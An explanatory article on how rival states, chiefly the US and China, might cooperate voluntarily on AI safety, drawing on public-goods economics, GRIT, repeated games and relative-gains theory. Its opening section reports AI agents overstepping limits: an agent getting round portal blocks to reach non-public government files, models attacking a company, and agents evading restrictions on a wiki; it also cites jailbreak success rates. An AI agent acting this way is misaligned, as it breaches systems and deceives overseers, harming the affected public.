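# Voluntary cooperation between rival states on AI safety

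## What rival states can share on AI safety

Rival states cooperate voluntarily on AI safety when they work together, without a binding treaty, to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. They may warn each other of accidents, compare ways of testing a model or agree on a common standard. Rival states treat each other as military or strategic adversaries but keep diplomatic relations. The United States and China are the main example today, as the United States and the Soviet Union were during the Cold War.

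An incident in Australia shows why governments that distrust each other might still want such an arrangement. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks online with little supervision, was gathering figures on public medical spending from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got round blocks on the portal and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records, and Australian ministers rated the damage as minor but were angrier about the delay in being told. Australia's own systems had missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI did not tell his government until 10 September, twelve weeks later, according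 to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Australia's government, an American ally, complained to OpenAI's chief executive and opened an investigation, but had no reason to suspect that Washington had ordered an attack. A Chinese ministry with the same log files might well suspect a state-ordered attack, and so might an American agency that traced an intrusion to a Chinese developer. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing similarly said in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that where trust is low, people cannot tell a malfunction from a decision.

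Chinese officials have followed these incidents closely. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. China's Ministry of State Security later published a warning about another episode, described in Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks*. OpenAI agents had reportedly taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June, posted more than 10,000 messages there and traded ways of evading restrictions. In a complaint similar to Albanese's, the ministry said that the companies involved had reportedly noticed the behaviour within weeks but had not promptly disclosed the details, and that similar activity then turned up on another platform.

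Washington and Beijing would both benefit if each could warn the other promptly and be believed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, conclude that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. A prompt, credible warning is a shared safety good, meaning something that lowers risk for every state once it exists. The economics of public goods explains why some shared safety goods need a rival's help and others do not.

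### When a state needs its rival

A public good is something that people cannot be kept from benefiting from, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A lighthouse is the textbook example, since its beam guides every passing ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it. Each shipowner would therefore like somebody else to pay, which economists call free riding, and fewer lighthouses get built than the shipowners would jointly want. Within a country, the government can solve the problem by taxing everybody, but no government stands above the United States and China. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper on possible international bodies for AI, treats safety as a public good that may attract too little money by default, and proposes an international research project to which many parties would contribute.

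Free riding undermines some public goods more than others. The economist Scott Barrett has studied why states supply some and neglect others. In *Why Cooperate?*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Barrett (2007) discussed asteroid deflection, polio eradication and climate change, where states' efforts combine in different ways. His book of the same name sorts such goods into single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts.

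A single best effort is enough when one state, or a few, can supply a good for everybody. If one country deflects an asteroid, the rest of the world is safe, and a weaker second attempt adds nothing. A published safety method is this kind of good. If an American laboratory found a reliable way to detect when a model is hiding what it can do and published the details, Chinese engineers could read them the same day, without permission or an agreement between the two governments.

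With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only the level of protection that the least careful participant provides. Polio, for example, can return to countries that have eliminated it for as long as the virus circulates anywhere. Containing dangerous AI models works in much the same way. If ten laboratories guard a model that can plan cyberattacks and an eleventh lets a comparable one out, attackers will use the eleventh laboratory's model. Software is also hard to recall. In 2026, the developer of the hacking tool Artex, whom the press identified as a Chinese engineer, took the original down, but copies kept spreading, according to an FBI alert reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

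In an aggregate effort, each country's contribution adds to the total. For example, every tonne of carbon dioxide that any country avoids emitting helps the climate by the same amount. Knowledge about AI accidents grows in roughly the same way, because developers learn something to guard against from each incident that another developer reports. Much of the slow work of testing models also adds up this way, since more testers find more faults.

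Let *a* and *b* be the efforts of two rival states, A and B, and *G* the protection that both enjoy. Then *G* = max(*a*, *b*) for a single best effort, *G* = min(*a*, *b*) for a weakest link and *G* = *a* + *b* for an aggregate effort. The table uses invented numbers, in which state A begins with an effort of 8 and state B with an effort of 3.

| Kind of good | Protection at the start | If A raises its effort to 10 | If B raises its effort to 5 |
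|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Weakest link | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Aggregate effort | 11 | 13 | 13 |

In the top row, A can ignore B. In the middle row, B's effort of 3 caps the result, so A gains nothing by exceeding it and has to persuade B to do more. In the bottom row, A can make up for some of B's inaction by doing more itself, but not all of it. For example, American testers cannot examine a Chinese model that its developer has not released, and nobody but the developer may know about an accident in a Chinese data centre. When the rival does a large share of the world's advanced AI work, the part that only the rival can contribute is also large.

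Real cases fit these formulas loosely. Containment depends only partly on the weakest link, because a hospital that keeps its software up to date will suffer less from a stray agent, wherever it comes from. Publishing a safety method gives everyone the knowledge, but the method protects people only when developers use it, so a state that wants its rival's laboratories to adopt it again depends on the weakest link. One country acting alone can therefore do a good deal for safety research but much less for safety in practice.

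Barrett's book also has chapters on two further tasks, coordination and mutual restraint. Coordination means agreeing on what states should do, as they did when they settled on a common system of time zones. States usually have little reason to abandon a common standard, because it is useful to the extent that others follow it. A shared vocabulary for AI accidents would be a standard of this kind. Mutual restraint means agreeing on what states should not do. A joint promise not to build a certain kind of AI model is an example, and it is much harder to keep because each side may gain by secretly breaking it.

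### Low stakes, non-binding arrangements and the three tracks

Cooperation has low stakes when a state loses little if the other side cheats, leaves or learns what is shared. Agreeing on a definition of an "AI incident" is one example. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. If the two governments agreed on an answer and one then ignored it, the other would have wasted some weeks of drafting. Joint tests of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon have higher stakes, because the testers would handle knowledge that neither state wants the other to have. Low-stakes cooperation can still be valuable, since a shared definition could matter a great deal during a real intrusion.

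A non-binding arrangement is a commitment between states that creates no duty under international law. Joint statements and most memoranda of understanding are non-binding. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed at a summit in Britain in 2023. A government that abandons such an arrangement may damage its reputation or lose the other side's help, but it faces no legal claim. Governments accept such terms partly because they can agree on them quickly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP in November 2026 that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

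Whether an agreement is legally binding does not determine how much it puts at risk. Two states could make a non-binding promise to exchange their most sensitive test results, which would risk a great deal, or sign a binding treaty on terminology, which would risk almost nothing. When people speak of starting small, they usually mean arrangements that are both non-binding and low in stakes.

Diplomats also sort talks by who sits at the table:

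- Track 1 brings together officials who speak for their governments. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing set up regular talks of this kind on the risks and benefits of AI. They did not agree on a name: in the official texts that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, the White House has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
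- Track 1.5 mixes officials with outside experts. The exchange in Singapore that produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes close to this type, though its organisers do not use the label. It gathered scientists from different parts of the world and looked for points on which researchers and policymakers agree.
- Track 2 consists of outside experts only. An example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists whose consensus statements Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, count among the notable calls for cooperation.

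Officials in Track 1 talks speak carefully because they can commit their governments. Scientists at a Track 2 meeting can explore ideas that no minister would yet defend, but they cannot promise that anybody will act on them. An incident channel, a designated line for one government to tell another about a serious event involving an AI system, eventually needs Track 1 because somebody with authority has to answer at each end.

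### Why the United States and China matter most

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of late 2026, American companies build the strongest of these, followed by Chinese companies. An AFP report carried by The Straits Times calls the two countries the world's leading AI powers. The size of the gap between them depends on the measure, and a lead in finished models can shrink faster than a lead in the chips used to train them. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds, and in November investigators were looking into alleged smuggling.

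Chan thinks President Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gives him more room to approve talks with Beijing. But Channel 4 News reports that Trump also believes "whoever wins AI, wins", a view that leaves little room for anything that might help China catch up. Scholars of international relations call this a concern about relative gains, meaning what one state gains from cooperation compared with what its rival gains. Washington may see a shared project as a bad deal if China learns more from it, even if the project makes both countries safer. The particular fear is leakage, where a rival gains capability or sensitive information through work meant only to improve safety.

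The United States and China combine more frontier AI development with more mutual suspicion than any other pair of states. An agreement between the United States and its allies could cover American laboratories but not Chinese ones. That omission could cancel the benefit where safety depends on the weakest participant, and it removes one of the largest contributors where safety depends on everyone's combined effort. Countries with smaller AI industries feel the effects, as Australia and Germany did in 2026, but they can do little to prevent them because the developer is under another government's jurisdiction. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, and each expects the other to hack it. Either could mistake a stray AI agent for the start of an attack, while the same incident between friendly states would cause embarrassment.

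### Four positions

Advocates of starting small want the United States and China to begin with modest technical work, without waiting for shared laws. Such work could include the joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing (staged attacks that expose a model's weaknesses) that Daniel Castro recommends in an article summarised by ITIF, an American technology think tank. Opponents of cooperation argue that help with AI would strengthen an adversary. They base this on a judgement like that of the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), that American and Chinese goals for the world order are "fundamentally at odds". Supporters of binding limits want enforceable rules because they consider a promise that a state can drop at will too weak for dangers of this size. Beijing calls for cooperation on equal terms. Channel 4 News found that many people in China regard American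 warnings of human extinction as partly an attempt to hold their country back.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Those who would start small and those who would withhold disagree about whether states can share safety work without also sharing capability. If a test method or a containment technique also makes the rival's models stronger, sharing it is not a low-stakes step. The case for binding limits is strongest if voluntary arrangements tend to collapse under strain, so it matters why some have lasted. It also matters whether small arrangements lead to larger ones, a process known as spillover, because modest steps that lead nowhere may use up the time in which governments could have negotiated limits. All four camps also make claims about what the other side will do once talks begin, and readers can partly check these against what AI diplomacy has produced so far.

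## The case for starting small with a rival

In 1943, the political scientist David Mitrany published *A Working Peace System*, a pamphlet on how states might keep the peace after the Second World War. Many planners were drafting constitutions for a new league of nations or a world federation. Mitrany expected governments to resist handing power to a body that included countries they feared, so he proposed that they begin with practical jobs instead. States that needed to run trains across a border or stop an epidemic would set up a body for that one job, give it only the members and powers the job required, and leave their other quarrels alone. Political scientists call this approach functionalism.

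In *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), Mitrany complained that reformers were readier to fight over a theory than to work together on a problem. "I do not represent a theory," he wrote. "I represent an anxiety." He owed part of his approach to James Arthur Salter, a British official who had helped to run Allied shipping in the First World War. *Experiments in international administration* (2015) recounts that Salter promoted international advisory bodies whose experts kept their ties to national ministries. They could settle a technical point with a foreign colleague and then take it home to the people who would act on it. According to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), the drafters of the United Nations Charter took account of Mitrany's ideas when they provided for specialized agencies.

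But Salter's shipping experts worked for allies. Functionalism explains how two states can share a task once both have started on it, and its supporters also hope that cooperation on easy tasks will spill over to harder ones. The theory doesn't explain why a government would make the first move towards an adversary that might take what it was offered and give nothing back.

### Kennedy's experiment

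The American psychologist Charles Osgood took up that problem in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought the United States and the Soviet Union were each doing nothing in the hope of forcing concessions from the other. He proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, in which one side takes a conciliatory step without bargaining for it first. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that the step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state that takes it, yet large and plain enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responds with a comparable step, the next one can be bigger. If it doesn't respond, the first state can reverse course and lose little.

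Osgood added rules, which the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes. A state should announce each step publicly before carrying it out, describe it as part of a deliberate policy and invite the other side to reciprocate in some form. It should spread its steps over different fields, including science and culture as well as weapons. It should also keep going for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or a quarrel breaks out elsewhere. These rules make it harder for a suspicious rival to explain a gesture away. The rival could otherwise dismiss an unannounced pause in weapons testing as a technical delay, or a single concession as a trick.

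President Kennedy seemed to try something of the kind in June 1963, when he announced in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Within ten days of the speech, negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the two governments. The Soviet Union also held off atmospheric tests while the two sides negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Bunn adds that both sides cut their defence budgets, their production of nuclear weapons material and their troops at the front in Central Europe.

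These exchanges had begun to stall by the autumn. In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argues that they had worked too well. Moscow had started to offer steps of its own, so Washington had to either match them or spoil the new mood, and it risked losing control of the process. West Germany was objecting bitterly, and an American election year was approaching. A government that opens with a small step therefore needs to know what it will do if the rival reciprocates.

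It is harder to say how much credit GRIT deserves. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s or so, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The two governments had been negotiating over a test ban on and off since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them both, so they might have reached the same agreements without an opening gesture. Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* counts President George H. W. Bush as a later user of the approach, but GRIT's defenders still have few cases to cite. Still, the events of 1963 show that a hostile government can respond to a small public step within days.

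### When cheating does not pay

The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked what keeps such exchanges going. His book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose states A and B promise to tell each other about serious AI accidents. Each would like to hear about the other's accidents but hide its own. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

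| | B reports | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A hides | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, A should hide no matter what B does, because 5 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had reported honestly.

Repetition changes each state's incentives, because a state that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation later. Let *r* be the reward when both states report, *t* the temptation payoff for a state that hides while the other reports, and *p* the punishment payoff when both hide. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. A government has a low *w* if it is impatient or expects the arrangement to collapse soon. Suppose each state reports as long as the other has always done so, and hides permanently after a single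 breach.

Under this permanent retaliation, reporting in every round is worth *r* + *wr* + *w*²*r* + …, which adds up to *r*/(1 − *w*). A state that cheats gets *t* now and *p* in every later round, worth *t* + *wp*/(1 − *w*). Honest reporting is at least as good as cheating when

*w* ≥ (*t* − *r*)/(*t* − *p*)

In *Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate a threshold of one half for the payoffs in the table above. When they raise the temptation to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9. The next table compares these two results to those for a case with less temptation and a case in which every payoff is a tenth of its original size.

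| *t*, *r*, *p* | Gain from cheating once (*t* − *r*) | Loss in each later round (*r* − *p*) | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3.5, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Shrinking every payoff to a tenth leaves the threshold at 0.5, because the gain from cheating and the later loss shrink together. Making a project smaller therefore doesn't by itself make it easier to sustain. It becomes easier when the temptation to cheat falls relative to the lasting gain. If *t* drops from 5 to 3.5, for example, even a rather short-sighted government would keep its word. Swapping advice on how to organise a test may well meet this condition, because a state gains little by taking advice and giving none back, but swapping even a few dangerous test results does not.

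Small steps can also help by coming more often. A government that gives next year a weight of only 0.4 cannot sustain a yearly exchange that needs 0.5. If the two sides split the exchange into monthly parts, the same government, no more patient than before, gives the next round a weight of about 0.93. Splitting the exchange works only if each side can spot cheating within the month. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, credits the general idea of spreading payoffs over time to Axelrod and to the economist Thomas Schelling.

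Low stakes also help before the first round, when neither state knows whether the other will cooperate, because a state that loses little by being cheated can begin with very little trust. Suppose that *w* is 0.8, and that B will either report until A cheats or hide whatever happens. With the original payoffs, reporting in the first round gains A 6 points compared with hiding from the start if B is willing to cooperate, and loses it 1 point if B is not. A should therefore try if it sees at least one chance in seven that B is willing. If A's payoff for reporting to a rival that hides were −5 instead of 0, A would need to see at least an even chance.

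Permanent retaliation is a harsh assumption, and few governments would carry it out. In tit-for-tat, the strategy most closely associated with Axelrod, a player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, so a player that cheats can restore cooperation by cooperating again. This forgiveness weakens the deterrent. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan (2008) include an example in which cooperation requires a weight on future payoffs above 2/3 under permanent retaliation and above 12/13 under tit-for-tat.

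A state can retaliate only if it recognises a breach, and Oye points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of what would break the terms of détente. Accident reporting is vulnerable to this problem because a state that never notices an accident cannot know that its rival has hidden one. Australia's own systems, for instance, missed the intrusion into its Medicare portal. Oye also observes that the game must stay roughly the same from round to round, which would not be the case after a surprise attack. A government that believes whichever country first builds very advanced AI will gain a decisive lead may see the next few years as a single round, and the prospect of later cooperation will then do little to restrain it.

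### Where neither side gains by cheating

Some joint work avoids the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Washington and Beijing each draft a scale for the severity of AI accidents. If both adopt the American scale, Washington gets a payoff of 3 and Beijing gets 2. If both adopt the Chinese scale, the payoffs are reversed. If they use different scales, nobody can compare reports and both get 0. They may argue at length over which scale to use, but once they have settled on the American one, Beijing would fall from 2 to 0 by abandoning it, so Washington does not need to watch for cheating.

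Arthur Stein draws this distinction in *Coordination and collaboration*, an article on how self-interested states come to make joint decisions. He says that coordination, such as choosing a scale, is self-enforcing and that states can achieve it through conventions. Collaboration, which the prisoner's dilemma calls for, is in his account more formalized and needs mechanisms to support it. Chinese and American developers already coordinate in some areas. According to the magazine article *MAD problem*, some of China's biggest laboratories, including Baidu, have adopted open-source code that developers at Anthropic, an American AI company, wrote to govern how AI agents communicate.

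Common standards are thus a natural place to begin, but agreeing on them does little to show that rivals would cooperate when either could gain by defecting. When states cooperate, Oye advises checking first whether either had anything to gain by defecting. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, acknowledges that this may sound like low-hanging fruit, and it is hard to see what either country would have gained by taking the opposite view. Such an agreement is weak evidence that the two governments would report their own accidents.

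### How to invite a rival

A sound project can fail because of who proposes it, where the parties meet or how the offer looks to the other side. A neutral host deals with part of this problem. In 1972, while American forces were still fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam, the United States and the Soviet Union helped found the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre in Austria, where neither had to work on the other's territory. Officials worried about spying, but the institute did only non-secret research, and theft never became a major problem. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes IIASA as the model for a joint AI safety institute, with a treaty to follow only as trust builds.

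*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) proposes a similar role for Britain. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could discuss risk management with each superpower and keep a conversation going when relations between them worsen. But Britain is an American ally, and Beijing may see it as a useful go-between without accepting it as neutral.

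The choice of delegates matters as much as the venue. The two governments first met officially to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Knight and Singer say the meeting failed because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and American controls on chips. Much like Salter, they recommend including specialists who work outside government but close to it, such as researchers from Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution. Specialists can also keep meeting when official relations are poor. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting at Fudan University in March 2026, where researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. But participants cited in *MAD problem* said that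 unofficial talks often lacked the technical experts needed to align standards.

Terms should be symmetrical, so that accepting them does not look like submission. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* draws on the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's account of the failed 1960 summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. In her telling, Khrushchev was close to pursuing détente and would have continued even after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted American spying abilities. An offer to teach Chinese engineers about safety could cause similar resentment. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) has each country teach the other. American researchers have more experience with frontier safety, and Chinese regulators have spent four years running mandatory registration and testing of models.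 Osgood's rule about public announcements also needs care, because a rival may feel cornered by an offer it first hears about on television.

The best offers are worth making even if the rival refuses. If an American institute publishes a guide to running safety tests, American laboratories can use it whatever Beijing decides. Sheehan bases his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel," on this principle. Each country reduces the dangers because its own security requires it, and the two share what they learn. Such offers are also hard to exploit in bargaining, because Beijing cannot demand concessions in return for something Washington would do anyway.

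An invitation is easier to accept if a state is free to leave, since its government can tell domestic critics that it may do so at any time. When cooperation is repeated, a state can also leave to punish a partner that cheats. But a partner can leave once it has what it came for, so the two sides would do well to spread the benefits over time and not hand over the most valuable material at the first meeting.

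### The case applied to AI

Knight and Singer begin by arguing that somebody could use an American or a Chinese model to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid in either country, so each government has a stake in how well the other's laboratories test and guard their models. They cite American government research on R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safety controls, drew harmful responses from it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for comparable American systems. The figures come from one side of the rivalry and cover only one Chinese model, which is now old, but they illustrate why an American might want Chinese testing to improve.

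They propose that the two countries share their methods of looking for dangers but not what they find. Experts could discuss how to design a red-teaming experiment, when to use language models in place of human testers, and how to probe a model that browses the web or writes code on its own. They could also discuss biology studies that measure whether people with different levels of expertise do better at laboratory work with an AI model's help than with published literature alone. The two sides could compare laboratory security and how they choose harmless experiments to stand in for dangerous ones. They would not exchange the prompts that make models misbehave, or the biological or chemical knowledge that makes a model dangerous.

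Knight and Singer apply a similar rule to safeguards. States can discuss filters and usage restrictions that sit outside a model, but not anything that requires access to its inner workings. These limits lower *t* in the repeated game, because a government that listened and contributed nothing would gain only advice on laboratory procedure, a small gain for ending the exchange.

Knight and Singer offer gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, revealed that he had secretly altered the genes of newborn twins, and scientists around the world condemned him. International bodies encouraged China to develop ethical standards, and a bipartisan group of American senators introduced a resolution promoting cooperation. China then outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer say its rules now match Western ones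 "at least on paper". The case suggests that Beijing will adopt foreign safety norms when a scandal has made them attractive, but it is less clear how much the offer of cooperation contributed.

On the eve of the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, Singer made a narrower recommendation in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He wanted the two governments to start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. He thought the timing was better than in 2024 because China had begun to invest in the subject. Shanghai AI Lab had published its own evaluations, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said the results were similar to his company's. Singer rejected any "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese promises,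 and thought a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable. Sheehan agrees, and thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain over chips.

In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an opinion piece for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, Daniel Castro (2025) proposes that researchers in both countries start by recording cases in which an AI system violates safety expectations, for instance by producing malicious code, and comparing their data. They would then run joint red-team exercises under academic or multilateral arrangements that strictly protect intellectual property. Castro maintains that none of this "requires trust or political alignment". That is nearly right for red-teaming methods, because a state that contributes honestly loses little if the other does not. It is less convincing for accident reports, because both sides have embarrassing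 things to hide and omissions are hard to detect. Castro also cites collaboration between American and Soviet laboratories on reactor safety and the security of nuclear material, but the best-known laboratory programme for securing nuclear material dates from the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Castro hopes these modest steps will reduce duplicated research and clarify which dangers need containing. Sheehan puts more weight on what each government learns about the other. In his view, leaders who know nothing of a rival's safety work will assume that it does none, and will race harder. He does not expect American officials to take a Chinese official's word that his government takes a danger seriously, but he says a few hours of technical conversation often show whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. He calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding,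 as opposed to trust in its intentions. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* likewise proposes starting with an exchange of information, without expecting agreement.

Early contact may also prepare rivals for later cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reviews American efforts to share nuclear safety technology, including the locks called permissive action links. A history of contact helped those efforts succeed with the Soviet Union, while the lack of one hindered them with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise favoured sharing. If AI follows the same pattern, modest contact now keeps open the possibility of closer work later, even if the early meetings produce nothing.

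Knight and Singer acknowledge that China lacks America's technical infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks, and that the value of cooperation is limited by the capacity both sides bring to it. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops. Robert Wright, who favours closer relations with China, doubts that the two countries can confine themselves to such narrow work. In Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he argues that safety will require increasingly detailed coordination, supported by deep economic, cultural and scientific ties.

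The most awkward concession is that safety work can also make a rival's AI more capable or dangerous. Sheehan says that in some areas, testing for a dangerous ability is close to learning how to build it. He would accept a technique that made a rival's model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, but those numbers are hypothetical, and there is no agreed way to measure either one. RAND warns that AI safety technologies often have other uses.

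## The case for withholding cooperation from a rival

Some opponents of cooperation would object to a joint safety project even if nothing leaked from it, because they worry about relative gains. The American political scientist Joseph Grieco gave this worry its best-known form in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was answering colleagues who thought international institutions could help states work together despite their distrust.

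Grieco started from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. A state that falls behind may have to face a stronger rival alone, so it cares about its position relative to other states as well as its own gains. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes Grieco's conclusion that a state will turn down even large gains if it believes its partner would gain more.

### Grieco's formula

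Let *V* be what a state gains from a deal, *W* what its rival gains, and *k* the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco wrote the value of the deal to the state, *U*, as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

If *k* were zero, the state would care only about its own gain. Grieco thought *k* was always above zero, even between allies. The state refuses the deal when *U* is below zero. If the rival gains more than the state does, *U* is below zero when *k* exceeds *V*/(*W* − *V*).

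Suppose a joint project would bring the United States a gain of 4 and China a gain of 6. Then *U* is 4 − 2*k*, and Washington refuses only when *k* exceeds 2, meaning that it gives a point of the gap more than twice the weight of a point of its own gain. If the gains were 2 and 8, the total would be the same, but *U* would be 2 − 6*k* and Washington would refuse once *k* exceeded one third. The table also includes an even split and a much smaller project.

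| Own gain, rival's gain | *U* if *k* = 0.2 | *U* if *k* = 1 | *U* if *k* = 3 | State refuses when *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | (never refuses) |
| 4, 6 | 3.6 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2, 8 | 0.8 | −4 | −16 | 1/3 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2 |

Reducing the gains from 4 and 6 to 0.4 and 0.6 leaves the threshold at 2. A smaller project is therefore no easier for a suspicious government to accept unless it also divides the gains more evenly.

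Opponents have reason to expect that cooperation on AI safety would benefit one side more than the other. American laboratories have more experience testing frontier models, so Chinese engineers would probably learn more than American ones from a frank exchange. A Chinese company whose models had passed a respected safety test might also win foreign customers from American competitors.

Some American officials talk as if *k* were very high. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has often spoken for the Trump administration on the AI talks, said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A government that meant this literally would reject any project from which China gained even slightly more than it did.

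The formula can also explain why a state would hurt itself to hold a rival back. If a ban on chip sales leaves the United States worse off by 1 and China worse off by 5, *U* is −1 + 4*k*, so the ban is worth having if *k* exceeds a quarter.

Lieshout, who accepted most of Grieco's assumptions, found that the formula was weaker than the argument it was meant to express. In his example, a state gains 25 and its partner gains 60. With a *k* of 0.7, *U* is 0.5, so the state accepts a deal that it should refuse according to Grieco's written argument. Lieshout also complained that Grieco had neglected what happens to a state that refuses. A state will join an alliance even if its partner gains far more, if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy.

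That complaint matters a good deal for AI. If the project with gains of 4 and 6 also prevented a disaster in which each country would lose 100, the gains would be 104 and 106, and Washington would refuse only if *k* exceeded 52. An opponent of cooperation can answer that a seminar on red-teaming is very unlikely to prevent the disaster. The dispute is then about how much danger a modest project removes, which the formula does not measure.

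### Two rivals or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that the problem shrinks as the number of competing states grows. Suppose state A has three equally important rivals and makes a deal that brings it 4 and one of them 6, while the other two get nothing. A loses ground to its partner, but its three rivals gain only 2 on average, so A improves its position overall and has no reason to refuse.

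With only two states, there is nobody else to gain ground on. Snidal accepted that relative gains do impede cooperation in that case, and the accident-reporting game described earlier shows how. Honest reporting brings both states 3 and produces no gap at all. But a state that hides while the other reports gets 5 to its rival's 0. It now enjoys the gap of 5 as well as the payoff of 5, so the temptation to cheat rises from 5 to 5 + 5*k*. The weight on the future needed to keep both sides honest becomes

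(2 + 5*k*)/(4 + 5*k*)

which is 0.5 when *k* is 0, 0.78 when *k* is 1 and 0.86 when *k* is 2. A government that gives the next round a weight of 0.8 would go on reporting in the first two cases and cheat in the last. Even a perfectly balanced exchange can therefore fail between two states that watch each other closely.

Snidal added that relative gains matter much less when the underlying problem is not a prisoner's dilemma. Choosing a common scale for the severity of AI accidents is one such problem. With the earlier payoffs of 3 for Washington and 2 for Beijing, Beijing would prefer no common scale only if its *k* exceeded 2.

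Robert Powell, another American political scientist, argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that *k*, a state's concern about the gap, depends on the constraints the state faces and is not a fixed taste. On this view, Washington should ask what Beijing could do with its extra gain. A shared accident scale would give Beijing nothing to use against the United States, while a better way of finding flaws in software might help it break into American networks. Powell's approach also makes the theory easier to test, because an analyst free to choose any *k* could explain every refusal by a high value and every agreement by a low one.

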